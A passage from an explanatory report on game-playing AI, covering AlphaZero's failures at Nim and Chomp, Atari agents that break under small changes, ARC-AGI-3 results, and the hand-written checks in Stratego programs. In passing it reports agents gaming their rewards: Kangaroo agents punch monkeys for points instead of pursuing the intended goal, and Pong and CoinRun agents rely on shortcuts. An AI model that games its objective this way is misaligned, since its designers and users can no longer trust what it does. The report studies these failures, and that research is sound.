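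The experiment shows that the network caused a large part of the errors. The games and the search must have contributed too, because a table that can store the perfect answer for all 3,840 positions still got a fifth of them wrong after 500 rounds of training. The table's value accuracy was about the same as the network's. Zhou and Riis nevertheless conclude that the AlphaZero training method itself is not the problem on this small board. They ran this test only on five heaps, where the network had done best, so it doesn't show what caused the collapse on seven.

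In the other experiment, the rules changed so that one player could take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other only from those of 3 and 7. A player who cannot move loses, so the best strategy is always to take a single counter and save the rest for later turns. The same network learned this within ten rounds of training.

This game removes parity, but it also makes the best strategy the same in every position, so the network doesn't need to compare heaps or calculate anything. Mistakes also matter less. In the opening position, the first player has 15 counters to the opponent's 10 and can take as many as five and still win. Of the 15 legal moves, 11 are winning, compared with one of 25 in ordinary Nim. A better comparison would be a game without parity in which the right move still depends on the whole board and is as hard to find by luck as in ordinary Nim.

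The network and the amount of training were also small. The LSTM's memory had 128 numbers. The program ran 50 simulations per move on five heaps and 100 on seven, compared with 800 in AlphaZero. The seven-heap opening has 49 legal moves, so 100 simulations are enough to try each one about twice. If each of 500 rounds used 100 games, as Zhou and Riis's description suggests, the player saw about 800,000 positions in training, many of them repeats, on a board with 645,120 possible positions.

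Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they did not try every reasonable setting, and say they did not aim to prove that AlphaZero can never master Nim. They note that the order of the heaps doesn't matter in Nim but affects an LSTM's output, so a network that ignores order might learn faster. They also report that PonderNet, a 2021 network that learns how many steps to use for each input, learned parity almost perfectly. Their prediction that an AlphaZero-style player would struggle with Nim came true, but the experiments don't separate the difficulty of parity from the effects of a small network and a short search.

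### A theorem about shallow networks

A mathematical argument can avoid the problem of small experiments by covering all networks of a certain kind. In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024, revised 2026), Riis proves that one class of network cannot play Nim perfectly on boards of every size.

The proof uses a result from the 1980s about circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates, where each gate may have any number of inputs. In the class of circuit families called AC⁰, the number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer, and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The result is that no family in this class can calculate parity for inputs of every length.

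Riis then shows that AC⁰ circuits can simulate a restricted type of neural network. Each unit adds up the weights of its active inputs and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. The weights and thresholds come from a fixed list that doesn't depend on the size of the board. If the smallest weight is 1/D and the largest threshold is W/D, at most W active inputs are enough to switch a unit on. A circuit can therefore replace the unit by checking every group of at most W inputs that would switch it on, which takes a limited number of AND and OR gates.

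Finding a winning move in Nim can require calculating parity. Suppose a board has one heap of two counters, and every other heap is empty or has one counter. The only winning move is to take both counters from the heap of two if the number of single-counter heaps is even, and just one of them if it is odd. A network that always found the right move would therefore be calculating parity, which these networks cannot do on arbitrarily large boards.

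The theorem's restrictions exclude most of the networks in this report. Ordinary networks put no fixed limit on the combined effect of their negative weights, and many rescale their activations according to the number of inputs. Constant-depth circuits with more general threshold gates can calculate parity. The theorem also describes only behavior as boards grow without limit, so it doesn't apply to any particular board, including one with seven heaps.

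The theorem does not cover Zhou and Riis's LSTM either, because it assumes a fixed number of steps, and an LSTM takes more steps when there are more counters to read. Riis shows how a network of this general type could play perfectly. It reads the heaps one by one, adding each to a running nim-sum with ⊕, then reads the board again to find a heap it can reduce. Such a network can easily carry out the rule, so the LSTM probably failed to learn it.

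Riis also describes how playing out games can reveal parity. If both sides always take a single counter, the game lasts as many moves as there are counters, so the first player wins exactly when the total is odd. That gives the last binary digit of the nim-sum, and three similar strategies give the other digits for heaps of up to 15. Riis trained a network to imitate these four strategies on a board with 20 heaps. By playing them out, the program correctly classified all 2,000 test positions as won or lost, although two of the imitated strategies produced the right result only about 74% of the time. But Riis designed the strategies by hand, and he doesn't claim that self-play would discover them.

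### One board or two

Riis's other experiment gave the network information about what had just changed. Suppose the heaps are 3, 5 and 6, which have a nim-sum of 0, and the opponent reduces the five to four. The change is 5 ⊕ 4 = 1, so the winning reply is to change another heap by the same amount, for example by reducing the three to two, since 3 ⊕ 2 = 1. A player who sees only the current board has to calculate the whole nim-sum, but one who also sees the board before the opponent's move needs to look only at the heap that changed.

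He tested this on 20 heaps of up to 15 counters each, with a million examples, 80% of them for training and the rest for checking the results. In every example, the earlier board had a nim-sum of 0, and a random move had then disturbed it. The network had to choose a move that restored 0. One version received only the current board, and the other received both boards:

| Passes through the training data | Current board only | Both boards |
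|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 8% | 20.9% |
| 23 | about 8% | 53.8% |
| 45 | about 8% | 87.6% |
| 67 | about 8% | 98.9% |
| 178 | about 8% | over 99.99% |

A random legal move would be right about 7% of the time on boards like these, so the version with one board learned almost nothing useful. This run had no self-play and no wrong labels, and the input gave heap sizes in binary, which should have made the nim-sum easier to calculate. Noise from self-play therefore can't be the only reason networks fail to learn the nim-sum.

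The two-board version learned in stages. After 23 passes, it failed on 46,206 of 100,000 test positions, and all but two of these failures were wrong only in the last binary digit of the change.

The success of the two-board version is not evidence that it learned the nim-sum, because Riis guaranteed that the earlier board had a nim-sum of 0. The network therefore never had to work out whether a position was won or lost. A real player has this guarantee only after making a winning move, which requires the full calculation. Riis ran each version only once, and both were small networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, so a different network or training method might have learned from one board.

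### Connect Four

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) looks for the same gap between winning and perfect play in two other games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. Each player has their own colour, so the game is not impartial. A hand-coded solver can calculate the exact result of every move, and shows that the first player can force a win by starting in the middle column.

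The researchers trained an AlphaZero-style player three times, with 14,000 games of self-play in each run. They had the trained players play 60 games against themselves and compared every move with the solver's choice. The players matched the solver on 1,700 of 2,165 moves, or 78.5%. Every game contained at least one mistake, and on average the first came within the first two moves. On 56 positions reached by random play, the players matched the solver 59% of the time.

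The solver ranks faster wins above slower ones and slower losses above faster ones, so a move that wins more slowly than necessary counts as a mistake. The match rate therefore understates how often the players kept the best result available to them. In one sample game that Kong and colleagues publish, the players departed from the solver's choice on eight of 39 moves. Five of these changed the result, including the first move of the game, which turned a win into a loss.

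Kong and colleagues describe this as strong but imperfect play. It is unclear how strong the players were, because the evidence is mostly their agreement with the solver, not matches against people or other programs. The training was also very short by AlphaZero's standards.

The games show how self-play produces wrong labels. In 14% of the positions that the solver marked as lost for the player to move, that player still won because the opponent made a mistake.

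### Chomp

The other game was Chomp, which is impartial like Nim. Players start with a rectangular bar of chocolate whose top left square is poisoned. On each turn, a player picks a square and removes it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned square loses.

A theorem from the 1930s shows that every position in an impartial game of this kind is equivalent to a single Nim heap. The size of that heap is the position's Grundy number, which is the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that is not the Grundy number of any position one move away. A position is lost exactly when its Grundy number is 0. In Nim, the Grundy number is the nim-sum, which is quick to calculate. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Chomp on rectangular boards in general, and Kong and colleagues' solver must work through the positions one at a time.

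Square boards are an exception. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a single row and a single column of equal length. Whenever the opponent then moves in the row or column, the first player makes the same move in the other. In sample games on 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards, the self-taught player opened this way and copied every move correctly.

On boards that were one square longer in one direction, it failed. Kong and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to show the network the last three boards instead of one, an idea they took from Riis. The other was to add the solver's best moves to the training targets, with the same network, search and self-play. These are the results, with 60 complete games for each row:

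| Game and training | Moves matching the solver | Games with no mistakes | Random positions matching the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, self-play only | 78.5% | 0 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four, with solver's moves | 84.9% | 0 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp 9 × 10, self-play only | 60.9% | 0 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9 × 10, three boards | 48.3% | 0 | 6 of 34 |
| Chomp 9 × 10, with solver's moves | 94.8% | 34 | 34 of 34 |
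| Chomp 10 × 11, self-play only | 47.4% | 0 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10 × 11, three boards | 46.3% | 0 | 10 of 35 |
| Chomp 10 × 11, with solver's moves | 100% | 60 | 29 of 35 |

With self-play alone, the player got the first move wrong in all 60 games on each Chomp board. In the sample games, most mistakes came early. When few squares were left, the player usually found the winning moves, probably because a search of 800 simulations can cover much of a small board.

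Showing three boards did not help, and it made play worse on the smaller board. Kong and colleagues point out that a move in Nim changes one heap, while a move in Chomp can remove a large block and affect the options everywhere else. Comparing two boards therefore doesn't reveal a simple correct reply. Riis's guarantee also did not hold, since the earlier boards in self-play were not always lost positions.

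The solver's moves largely closed the gap in Chomp, so the network could play much better than self-play had taught it to. It may still not have learned a general rule. A 10 × 11 board has only 352,716 possible positions, compared with about 10²⁴ on Riis's 20-heap Nim board, so the network could have memorised many of the ones that matter. On that board, the player made no mistakes in complete games against itself but missed the winning move in six of 35 random positions.

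This remedy also requires a solver that already plays perfectly, so it is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for solving it. Anyone with the solver could use it to play instead. That is the obvious choice for small boards, but the number of positions grows very quickly with board size, and a 20 × 21 board has about 269 billion.

For Nim, a hand-coded player is better than a self-taught one in every respect, because it is perfect, readable and predictable. That advantage depends on people having found the rule. In rectangular Chomp, a short proof shows that the first player can always win. If removing only the bottom right square were a losing move, the opponent would have a winning reply. But every reply would also remove that square, so the first player could have made the same move at the start. The proof doesn't show what the winning move is, and nobody knows a general strategy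 that a programmer could write down.

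## Video-game agents and the objects on the screen

No solver exists for most Atari video games, so researchers can't check a program's every move against perfect play, as they did for Connect Four and Chomp. Instead, they can alter a game slightly, for example by moving the player's paddle, and see whether a trained program still plays well. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), published in 2015, learned dozens of Atari games with one design and matched or beat a professional games tester in many of them. Its designers didn't specify what a ball or a paddle was, and the altered games help show whether it learned to recognize these objects.

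### Learning from pixels and a score

DQN's input is the last four screens, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels, so that movement is visible. For every possible action a, the network estimates Q(s, a), the total score it expects to gain after taking that action in situation s, with later points counting for slightly less. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. Training then moves the estimate towards

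r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over all actions a′

Here r is the points just gained, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Suppose the network's estimate for moving left is 3.0, the move gains 1 point, and the best estimate in the new situation is 2.5. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 2.5, or about 3.5, so training raises the estimate. TD-Gammon learned in a similar way from the difference between successive estimates. Simpler programs can keep these estimates in a table, but there are far too many possible images for that, according to *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university slides on DQN. DQN also stores past experiences and trains on random samples of them. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that DQN performed much worse without this stored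 experience.

DQN is the Atari program that Marcus contrasted with AlphaGo. It plays against the game rather than a copy of itself, so it doesn't use self-play.

Google Research compared DQN with people on a scale where random play is 0% and the professional tester is 100%. In Pong, where each side tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle, the score is points won minus points lost. Random play scores about −20.7 and the tester 14.6, so a program that scores 19 reaches 112%. It could earn that score by tracking the ball or by reacting to anything else on the screen that reliably moves with it.

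### Moving the paddle in Breakout

In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues compared two systems that learn to play Breakout. A3C, a standard deep reinforcement-learning agent, learns which action to take on each screen. Their own system, a Schema Network, learns rules about objects and uses them to plan.

A schema is a rule of the form "if all these conditions hold now, this will be true at the next step". For example, if the ball is next to a brick and the brick has a certain colour, the player gains a point. The system looks for rules that never make a false prediction in its training data, and keeps adding rules to cover events the existing ones miss. To choose its actions, it picks a reward that seems reachable and works backwards through the rules to find a way to get there.

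The researchers trained both systems on ordinary versions of Breakout and then tested them on altered ones without further training. These are the average scores:

| Change to the game | A3C, screen only | A3C, screen and object information | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
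| A single group of bricks that reappears elsewhere when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls to keep in the air, no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network's rules describe what happens between neighbouring objects, wherever they are on the screen. The rules all still hold when the paddle is raised, so the system only has to make a new plan. A3C learned actions instead of rules, and actions that suit one layout may not suit another. A3C still did worse when it was given information about the objects, so the Schema Network's advantage probably came from its rules and planning as well as from its input.

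The comparison has weaknesses. Kansky and colleagues don't report A3C's score on the unchanged game, so readers can't calculate how far its score fell. A3C's scores with the raised paddle also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. It trained for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what later Atari studies commonly use, though those studies use a different version of Breakout.

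### One painted line in Amidar

In Amidar, the player moves along a grid of lines, gains points for each segment it crosses for the first time, and must avoid five enemies. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) built their own copy of the game so they could change one thing at a time, and trained an improved version of DQN on it.

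With one segment already filled in at the start, the agent collected about a tenth of its usual reward, although the level was slightly closer to completion. Filling in a few segments or moving the player's starting point hurt its performance most. The agent often stood still, and some games ended before it had crossed a single segment. Other agents trained on these altered versions reached 77% and 90% of the original agent's normal reward, so the altered games were not much harder.

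A game of Amidar can never start with a segment filled in, so an agent could fail from that position and still be an expert in Zhou and Riis's sense. But Witty and colleagues also had the agent take over games that people or other agents had begun, and it played worse from those positions too.

The researchers compared the activations in the network's last layer with those from training. The agent performed worst in the altered positions whose activations were furthest from any seen in training, so a monitor could in principle use that distance as a warning. The agent's own forecasts would not have helped, because it always overestimated how much reward it would collect from unfamiliar positions.

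### The Pong agent that watches its opponent

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) used an agent whose decision rules people can read to find a shortcut in Pong. Their agents, called SCoBots, start from a list of the objects on the screen and calculate relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to play from these relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

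In the tree for Pong, the agent chose its move by comparing its own paddle's height with the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide.

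The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both the readable agents and ordinary deep agents that learned from pixels dropped to about the level of random play. Importance maps, another common method, highlight the parts of the screen that affect an agent's decision. They had not revealed this problem, because they marked the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that played sensibly.

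The readable agents' trees show directly what those agents relied on. The evidence for the deep agents is less direct, because a screen with no opponent is unfamiliar and might confuse a network for that reason alone. A more decisive test would be to move only the opponent's paddle and check whether the agent's paddle follows it.

The readable agent was easy to fix. After the researchers removed the opponent from its list of objects and retrained it, it could play with the opponent hidden, and it scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before.

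### Easier games, lower scores

A poor score on an altered game may only mean the game has become harder. Members of the same group therefore focused on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested trained agents on 32 variations of 17 Atari games. The table shows some of the scores before and after each change. Each score is an average over the middle half of the results. PPO and IMPALA are two later learning methods.

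| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout: new colour for paddle and ball | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: new colour for bricks | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Space Invaders: shields one pixel to the right | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 |
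| Star Gunner: flying enemies stay still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

DQN lost nearly all its points after a colour change, which suggests that it had no general idea of a paddle and a ball. But the results are less uniform than the paper's title suggests. Recolouring the bricks did little harm, and DQN's score in Star Gunner roughly quadrupled. IMPALA's score hardly fell in Pong, and its average over all the variations stayed above the level of expert humans, although it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that people also played. IMPALA has a more complex network than DQN and a different training method, so the study doesn't show which of these helped.

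In the human comparison, about 130 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. Scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze.

This arrangement favoured the people in two ways. They always played the variation last, after the most practice, and they could keep learning during those 15 minutes, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. Witty and colleagues' results for agents trained on the altered games suggest that an agent allowed to keep training might also have recovered. However, practice is unlikely to explain why an agent's score would fall from 123 points to 4 after a colour change that a person could understand at a glance.

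### Which failures were predictable

Knowing what an agent relied on would have been enough to predict some of these results:

| Change | What people could have known beforehand | Was the result predictable? |
|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent hidden or standing still | The readable agent followed the opponent's paddle | Yes for most agents, but not IMPALA's small loss |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys | Agents gained points by punching monkeys instead of climbing to the baby kangaroo | Yes |
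| Breakout: paddle moved | A3C had learned actions for one layout | A loss was likely, but not its size |
| Amidar: one segment filled | Every training game began from the same position | A loss was likely, but not its size |
| Breakout: new colours | The agents saw only pixels | Not that the paddle and ball would matter and the bricks would not |
| Space Invaders: shields moved one pixel | The agents saw only pixels | No |

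The Kangaroo result should be interpreted with some care, because removing the monkeys also removes a source of points. But a player can still score by collecting fruit and reaching the baby, and the agents almost never did either. Delfosse and colleagues had already noticed that punching monkeys earns more points than climbing. The agents had learned to score in a way the game's designers did not intend.

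Results in Freeway were the hardest to predict. The player guides a chicken across a busy road, and Blüml and colleagues tested two versions in which the cars stood still, arranged differently in each. PPO, which normally scored 31, improved to 39 in the first version and fell to about 8 in the second. IMPALA did the opposite, falling from 33 to 11 in the first and scoring 35 in the second. DQN fell from 27 to 6 or less in both. Someone who knew only that the agents had trained on moving traffic could have expected trouble, but couldn't have predicted which agents would struggle in which version.

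### Varied practice, human experience and chosen objects

Defenders of learned agents can reply that training on a single version of a game doesn't reward an agent for learning anything more general. Witty and colleagues found some support for this. When they began each training game with up to 50 random actions, so that the agent saw more varied positions, its reward on the altered games nearly doubled. Training for longer from the usual starting positions slightly reduced its ability to cope with changes.

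But variety in training helps only with the features that vary. CoinRun is a platform game with automatically generated levels, in which the player has to reach a coin. Delfosse and colleagues describe an experiment where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, agents went to the end of the level and avoided the coin. The agents had learned to cope with new obstacles by playing many different levels, but they never had to distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end because the two were always in the same place. To prevent such a mistake, a designer has to anticipate that distinction.

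People also bring years of experience to a new game. The participants in the 2025 study were 33 years old on average, and had long known that a ball stays the same ball when its colour changes. Blüml and colleagues' agents learned only from the game, but they played it far more than the participants did. They trained for 200 million frames, which is more than 900 hours at the Atari's 60 frames per second. This difference in experience may explain why people adapt so much better, but it doesn't make the agents any more reliable, because what an agent failed to learn still affects whoever uses it.

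Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that start from objects, which come closer to human habits. The SCoBots with decision trees lost about 20% overall and less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. As expected, changes of colour barely affected object-based agents, since their input identifies a paddle as a paddle whatever it looks like. Many changes to how a game works still caused large losses, because an agent can learn a shortcut from objects as easily as from pixels. For example, the Pong agent that followed its opponent had a complete list of the objects.

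These systems also depend on people to supply the objects. The SCoBots' list came from the game's memory, not from the screen, and Kansky and colleagues told their system which pixels belonged to a brick, a wall, the ball or the paddle. Small errors in detecting objects may be tolerable. When Delfosse and colleagues made their object-based neural agents miss 5% of the objects and misplace the rest by a few pixels, the agents played about as well in every game except Kangaroo. The list may also leave out something important, which is a more serious limit. Delfosse and colleagues say that Ms. Pac-Man would need a representation of the maze, which a list of objects doesn't provide.

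Human guidance can go wrong as well. In Skiing, where the player has to pass between pairs of flags, the researchers added a reward for staying close to the flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. After they also rewarded speed, the agent scored −6,530, compared with −23,004 without guidance and −4,336 for a human.

### ARC-AGI-3 and games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out what the controls do and what counts as success, and then plan how to achieve it. People can solve all the games. The best score by an AI model at launch was 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper on the benchmark.

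By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported much higher scores for a new OpenAI model. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness treats all companies' models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own method of managing long conversations and preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared this 99.9% with an earlier OpenAI model's 7.8% on the standard harness. A fair comparison, using the standard harness for both, still shows a very large gain, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

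Astra's scores depended more on its memory between turns than on how much it reasoned during each one. With OpenAI's method, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning effort setting, including none. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Astra also learned quickly. With OpenAI's method and the highest effort setting, it used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level on 96% of levels.

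Nobody gave Astra a list of objects. It kept notes on where things were, which control moved which part, and what to do in what order, in a shorthand it made up as it went along. This answers part of the objection to object-based agents, because the model chose the objects and relations itself. People can read these notes and check them against the game. But the notes may leave out some of the reasoning behind a move, and the harness with the higher score relies on reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see.

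ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. The result is still strong evidence that a learned system can form a working model of a game it has never seen. It is much weaker evidence about learning from scratch. DQN learned from pixels and a score alone, whereas language models such as Astra first learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including descriptions of objects, mazes, tools and the rules of other games. Astra's abstractions may come largely from that text. To find out, researchers would need to test whether a system that learned only by playing games could handle unfamiliar ones as well as Astra does.

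## Learned players combined with readable rules

People can check Astra's notes against the game because the notes name things visible on the screen. *Playing for More than the Win* (Epstein, 2022) argues that explanation depends on how a program represents what it knows. A symbolic representation uses terms its designers understand, such as a named feature or a written rule. A subsymbolic one, such as a network's weights, suits fast processing but is opaque. Epstein's example is the fork, a chess move that threatens at least two pieces at once. Deep Blue may have had a term for forks, but it couldn't indicate how much that term mattered to a decision. MuZero may have learned to detect forks, but probably in a form nobody would recognise.

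Epstein's account of checkers suggests that symbols alone are not enough for a program to explain its moves well. The program Chinook played with hand-made features, a stored proof that perfect play leads to a draw, and tables of 39 trillion endgame positions, yet the only reason it could give for rejecting a move was that there was a better one. Networks are also less opaque than she suggests, since McGrath and colleagues could read many human concepts from AlphaZero's activations. Epstein concludes that AI needs both a fast learned system and a slower, more accessible one. Researchers have combined the two in game players in several ways, and the readable part does a different job in each.

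### Hand-written checks in DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10 × 10 board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. When one piece attacks another, the players reveal both, and the weaker piece leaves the board. The spy is very weak but can capture the marshal, the strongest piece, by attacking it. A good player has to bluff and vary its moves, so DeepNash's network gives each move a probability, and the program picks one at random using those probabilities.

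Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained DeepNash by self-play, without human games or search. To keep self-play from going round in circles, DeepNash's training changes the reward r to

r′ = r − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + η log(π(b) / π_ref(b))

Here, a is the player's own move and b is the opponent's. For each move, π is the current probability and π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference strategy, while η sets the size of the correction. A player loses reward for choosing a move more often than the reference strategy does, which limits sudden changes in play. Once training has settled, the learned strategy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. As with other self-play methods, only the exact version provably approaches a Nash equilibrium.

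The trained network still made mistakes, and the team added several checks between the network and the board:

| Check | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability threshold | The network gave small probabilities to clear blunders | Remove moves below 3% and round the other probabilities |
| Limit on threats | DeepNash threatened the same piece over and over, which annoyed people and drew some games it could have won | After three such threats, usually forbid an immediate repeat |
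| Eagerness | The same | Tell the network that a draw for lack of attacks is closer than it is |
| Memory rules | The network's input covered too little of the game's history | Rule out some identities for a piece that passed up an obvious attack |
| Value check | An occasional obvious mistake could decide a game | Remove moves that look bad even under favourable assumptions |

The threshold needs no knowledge of Stratego. It matters because games are long. Suppose the network gives blunders a total probability of 0.1% at each turn. A game can last 2,000 moves, and DeepNash makes 1,000 of them, so its chance of blundering at least once is 63%. An opponent could benefit just by making waiting moves until DeepNash blunders. But the threshold can't be too high, because a player who always chooses the most likely move is predictable.

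The value check looks two moves ahead. If DeepNash attacks a hidden piece, the program assumes the piece is whichever type suits DeepNash best. It then picks the opponent's most damaging reply from a short list of those that are safe whatever the hidden pieces are. If the network's value for the resulting position is more than 0.05 below its value for the current one, the program drops the move. For example, if the current value is 0.40, it drops any move that leads to a value below 0.35.

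Anyone can check the list of safe replies against the rules of the game. The two values come from the network, so the value check misses a blunder if the network also misjudges the resulting position. In the matches against people, the value check affected fewer than 1.5% of DeepNash's turns. Neither the value check nor the memory rules significantly raised DeepNash's win rate against a version without them. That test may have missed their benefit, because a copy of DeepNash might not exploit DeepNash's mistakes as people do. The team learned of many of these mistakes from Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who played against successive versions.

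The memory rules show how a readable rule can make a failure predictable. One rule assumes that a player would always use the spy to attack a revealed marshal next to it. If a hidden piece stands next to DeepNash's revealed marshal and doesn't attack, the program rules out the spy in the information it passes to the network. An opponent who had read this rule could hold the spy back for a turn and then capture the marshal. Perolat and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions sometimes fail even in self-play, but found that the rules seemed to help against people. KataGo's passing rule carried a similar risk, since it stopped one attack and created an opening for another.

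### Ataraxos and the network that guesses hidden pieces

In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and reached third place in the site's rankings. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue that these results overstate DeepNash's strength. Most players had left Gravon by then, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it, including Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion.

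Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, beat Niemeijer by 15 games to 1, with 4 draws. He had three weeks for the 20 games and knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could have reused any weakness he found. Ataraxos and DeepNash have never played each other. When the team proposed a match, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

Ataraxos learned from 163 million games of self-play, with one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. Its training, like DeepNash's, penalises large departures from a reference strategy. The penalties and updates both start large and shrink as training proceeds. Sokota and colleagues put the cost of training below $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

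A third network, the belief network, guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. It learned from games between copies of the finished player, where the true identities were available as labels. It fills in the hidden pieces one at a time, taking its earlier guesses into account, and can produce many different possible armies for the same position. Ataraxos uses it at every turn:

1. The belief network generates a set of possible armies for the opponent.
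2. For every candidate move, the program plays on from these positions for up to 40 half-moves, with the move network choosing for both sides.
3. It averages the network's values for the positions it reaches.
4. It shifts its move probabilities towards the moves with better averages, and draws a move.

Leaving out a small term that pulls towards random play, the last step makes the new probability of a move proportional to

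p(a) · e^(q(a) / 0.02)

where p(a) is the move network's probability and q(a) the average value. If the network gives two moves 50% each and their averages are 0.32 and 0.30, the search changes the split to 73% and 27%.

Sokota and colleagues measured what the parts of this search contribute:

| How Ataraxos chooses its move | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network alone | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
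| Search that guesses as if the opponent had moved at random | 2,148 |
| Search that ignores the move network's probabilities | 1,733 |

The belief network accounts for about 70 of the 123 points that search adds, although the two figures' margins of error overlap slightly. In the last version, search is much worse than no search. It assumes that both sides will continue to play like Ataraxos, and when p(a) does not constrain it, it chooses moves that work only against such an opponent.

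Ataraxos learned without human games, and its final move comes directly from the adjusted probabilities, with no hand-written filter. But people wrote the exact rules and designed its input. About 450 grids describe the position, compared with 82 for DeepNash's whole input. Ataraxos's grids record which pieces have threatened, fled from or protected others, and where pieces were lost and in what kind of battle. Some mark pieces that could have attacked but didn't. DeepNash's memory rules use the same fact, but they also specify what to infer from it, that the piece is not a spy. Ataraxos learned what to infer through training, so an opponent can't look up the inference and plan a bluff around it.

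After a game, a person can check the belief network's guesses against the real pieces. This shows how often the network is right, but not why Ataraxos chose a move. The network learned from Ataraxos's own games, so its guesses may be less accurate against players with very different habits. To reduce this problem, the team randomly switched off parts of the network during training. The result against Niemeijer is good evidence that Ataraxos has no weakness an expert can find in 20 games. But KataGo also looked safe against human experts until Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat it, and Sokota and colleagues report no such test of Ataraxos.

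### Copying a network into a decision tree

DeepNash's checks cover only a few kinds of mistake. Another approach replaces the whole network with something a computer can check exhaustively. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method that copies a trained network's choices into a decision tree. Delfosse and colleagues' readable Pong agents were also decision trees in their final form.

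The simplest way to copy a player is to record its games and train a tree to imitate its moves. The tree then makes a small mistake, reaches a situation that the network never got into, and has no example to follow. VIPER deals with this by letting the tree play:

1. The network plays some games. In later rounds, the latest tree plays instead.
2. The network labels every situation from these games with the action it would have taken.
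3. The program adds the labelled situations to those from earlier rounds.
4. It draws a training sample in which situations with more at stake appear more often.
5. It trains a new tree on the sample and returns to the first step. After the last round, it keeps the best tree.

To decide how much is at stake in a situation s, VIPER calculates

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a

where V(s) is the score the network expects if it continues as usual, and Q(s, a) is the score it expects after taking action a first. When the ball in Pong is far away, the best action might be worth 0.90 and the worst 0.88, for a weight of 0.02. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst might be worth −0.10, for a weight of 1. The second situation is then 50 times as likely to enter the sample. The weighting keeps trees small, because the tree doesn't need extra branches to copy choices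 that hardly matter. In Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and answers) for a perfect score of 21, while the same procedure without weights needed 7,967.

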